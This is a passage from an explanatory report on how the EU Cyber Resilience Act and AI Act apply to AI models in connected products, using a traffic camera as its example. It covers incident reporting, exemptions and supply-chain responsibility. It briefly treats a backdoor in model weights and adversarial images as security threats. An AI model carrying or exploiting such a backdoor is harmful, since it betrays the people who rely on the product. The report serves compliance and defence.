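- a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available for a vulnerability, or within a month for an incident.

The reports go to a national response team and normally also to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. They will often come too late to protect the first victims, because the 24-hour reporting period starts only when the manufacturer learns of an attack. Over time, the reports could give authorities the figures on real attacks that researchers lack.

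It is less clear how the reporting duty applies to a tampered model. TechTarget lists malicious code in a product as one kind of severe incident, but a backdoor in the weights consists of numbers, not code. The backdoor might still qualify because of its effect on the product. *CRA reporting obligations*, by the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, suggests considering a voluntary report in uncertain cases.

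#### Old devices, edge sites and retrained models

The reporting duty covers products of any age and continues after support ends. The duty to fix flaws is narrower because, as Addleshaw Goddard explains, products that reach the market before 11 December 2027 are generally exempt from the Act's other requirements unless somebody substantially modifies them later. A camera sold in November 2027 could therefore run until 2037 without the Act ever requiring its maker to update it.

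Many edge sites also fall outside the Act. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), another law firm's summary, reports that the Commission's July 2026 guidance excludes software that customers only use remotely. The exception is remote processing that a product needs to work and for which the product's manufacturer is responsible. If the camera sent its pictures to a model in a telephone exchange, and the camera's maker controlled that model, the model would count as part of the camera. The Commission does not count the systems that distribute security updates as part of the product, so the product rules do not directly cover one of the most important shared components in a fleet. Telecom companies have separate security duties under the EU's NIS 2 Directive.

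Updating a product's AI model can also make it a new product in law. According to the law firm Orrick, this depends on whether the update changes the product's purpose, significantly alters its security risks or affects its compliance. Retraining the camera on pictures of snow would probably not count, but teaching it to read number plates probably would, and the maker would then have to reassess the product. *AI in every product*, by the law firm CMS, is stricter and treats fine-tuning (further training on new data) as a strong sign of substantial modification. The Commission's guidance is not binding, so courts may eventually have to decide which updates count.

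The EU amended its separate AI Act in 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation aligning AI Act cybersecurity requirement* records that a provision linking the two laws took effect on 2 August. According to Digital Policy Alert, the provisional agreement of May 2026 set cybersecurity duties for the high-risk uses listed in the AI Act's Annex III to start on 2 December 2027. That list includes safety components in road traffic management, so it may well cover the crossing camera.

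### Who is responsible when several companies are involved

Suppose a laboratory publishes a vision model, a company builds it into a camera, a city buys 300 of the cameras, and a telecom company runs the control plane that updates them. The Cyber Resilience Act places most of the responsibility on the camera company. CMS explains that any business that builds a model into a product and sells that product under its own name is the manufacturer, whether the model is free or comes from a paid service. The manufacturer must check the components it uses, and importers and distributors must check that the product complies.

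The laboratory has few duties under the Act if it gives the model away as open-source software. Many "open" models have licences that restrict their use, but Orrick notes that the exemption requires a licence with full rights to use, modify and share. A reseller that retrains the model to read number plates and resells the cameras could become a manufacturer itself.

The Act leaves much of the daily work to contracts. ETSI divides this work between developers, who create or adapt a model, and system operators, who deploy or maintain it. Developers must provide security updates where possible and tell operators about threats they cannot remove, such as altered images that still cause the model to make errors. Operators must test the system before using it, keep logs and deliver the updates. In this example, both the city and the telecom company fit ETSI's definition of an operator, so each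 could assume the other is installing the updates.

CISA and its partners advise settling such questions in writing with every supplier. They recommend contracts that require a list of software components, a warning if the supplier learns that the AI can give improper advice, and a way for the customer to turn AI features off. CMS suggests that companies ask who would file a report at 3 a.m. on a Sunday. The city should also ask who would stop a bad release at that hour, because its own staff may not have access to the telecom company's control plane.
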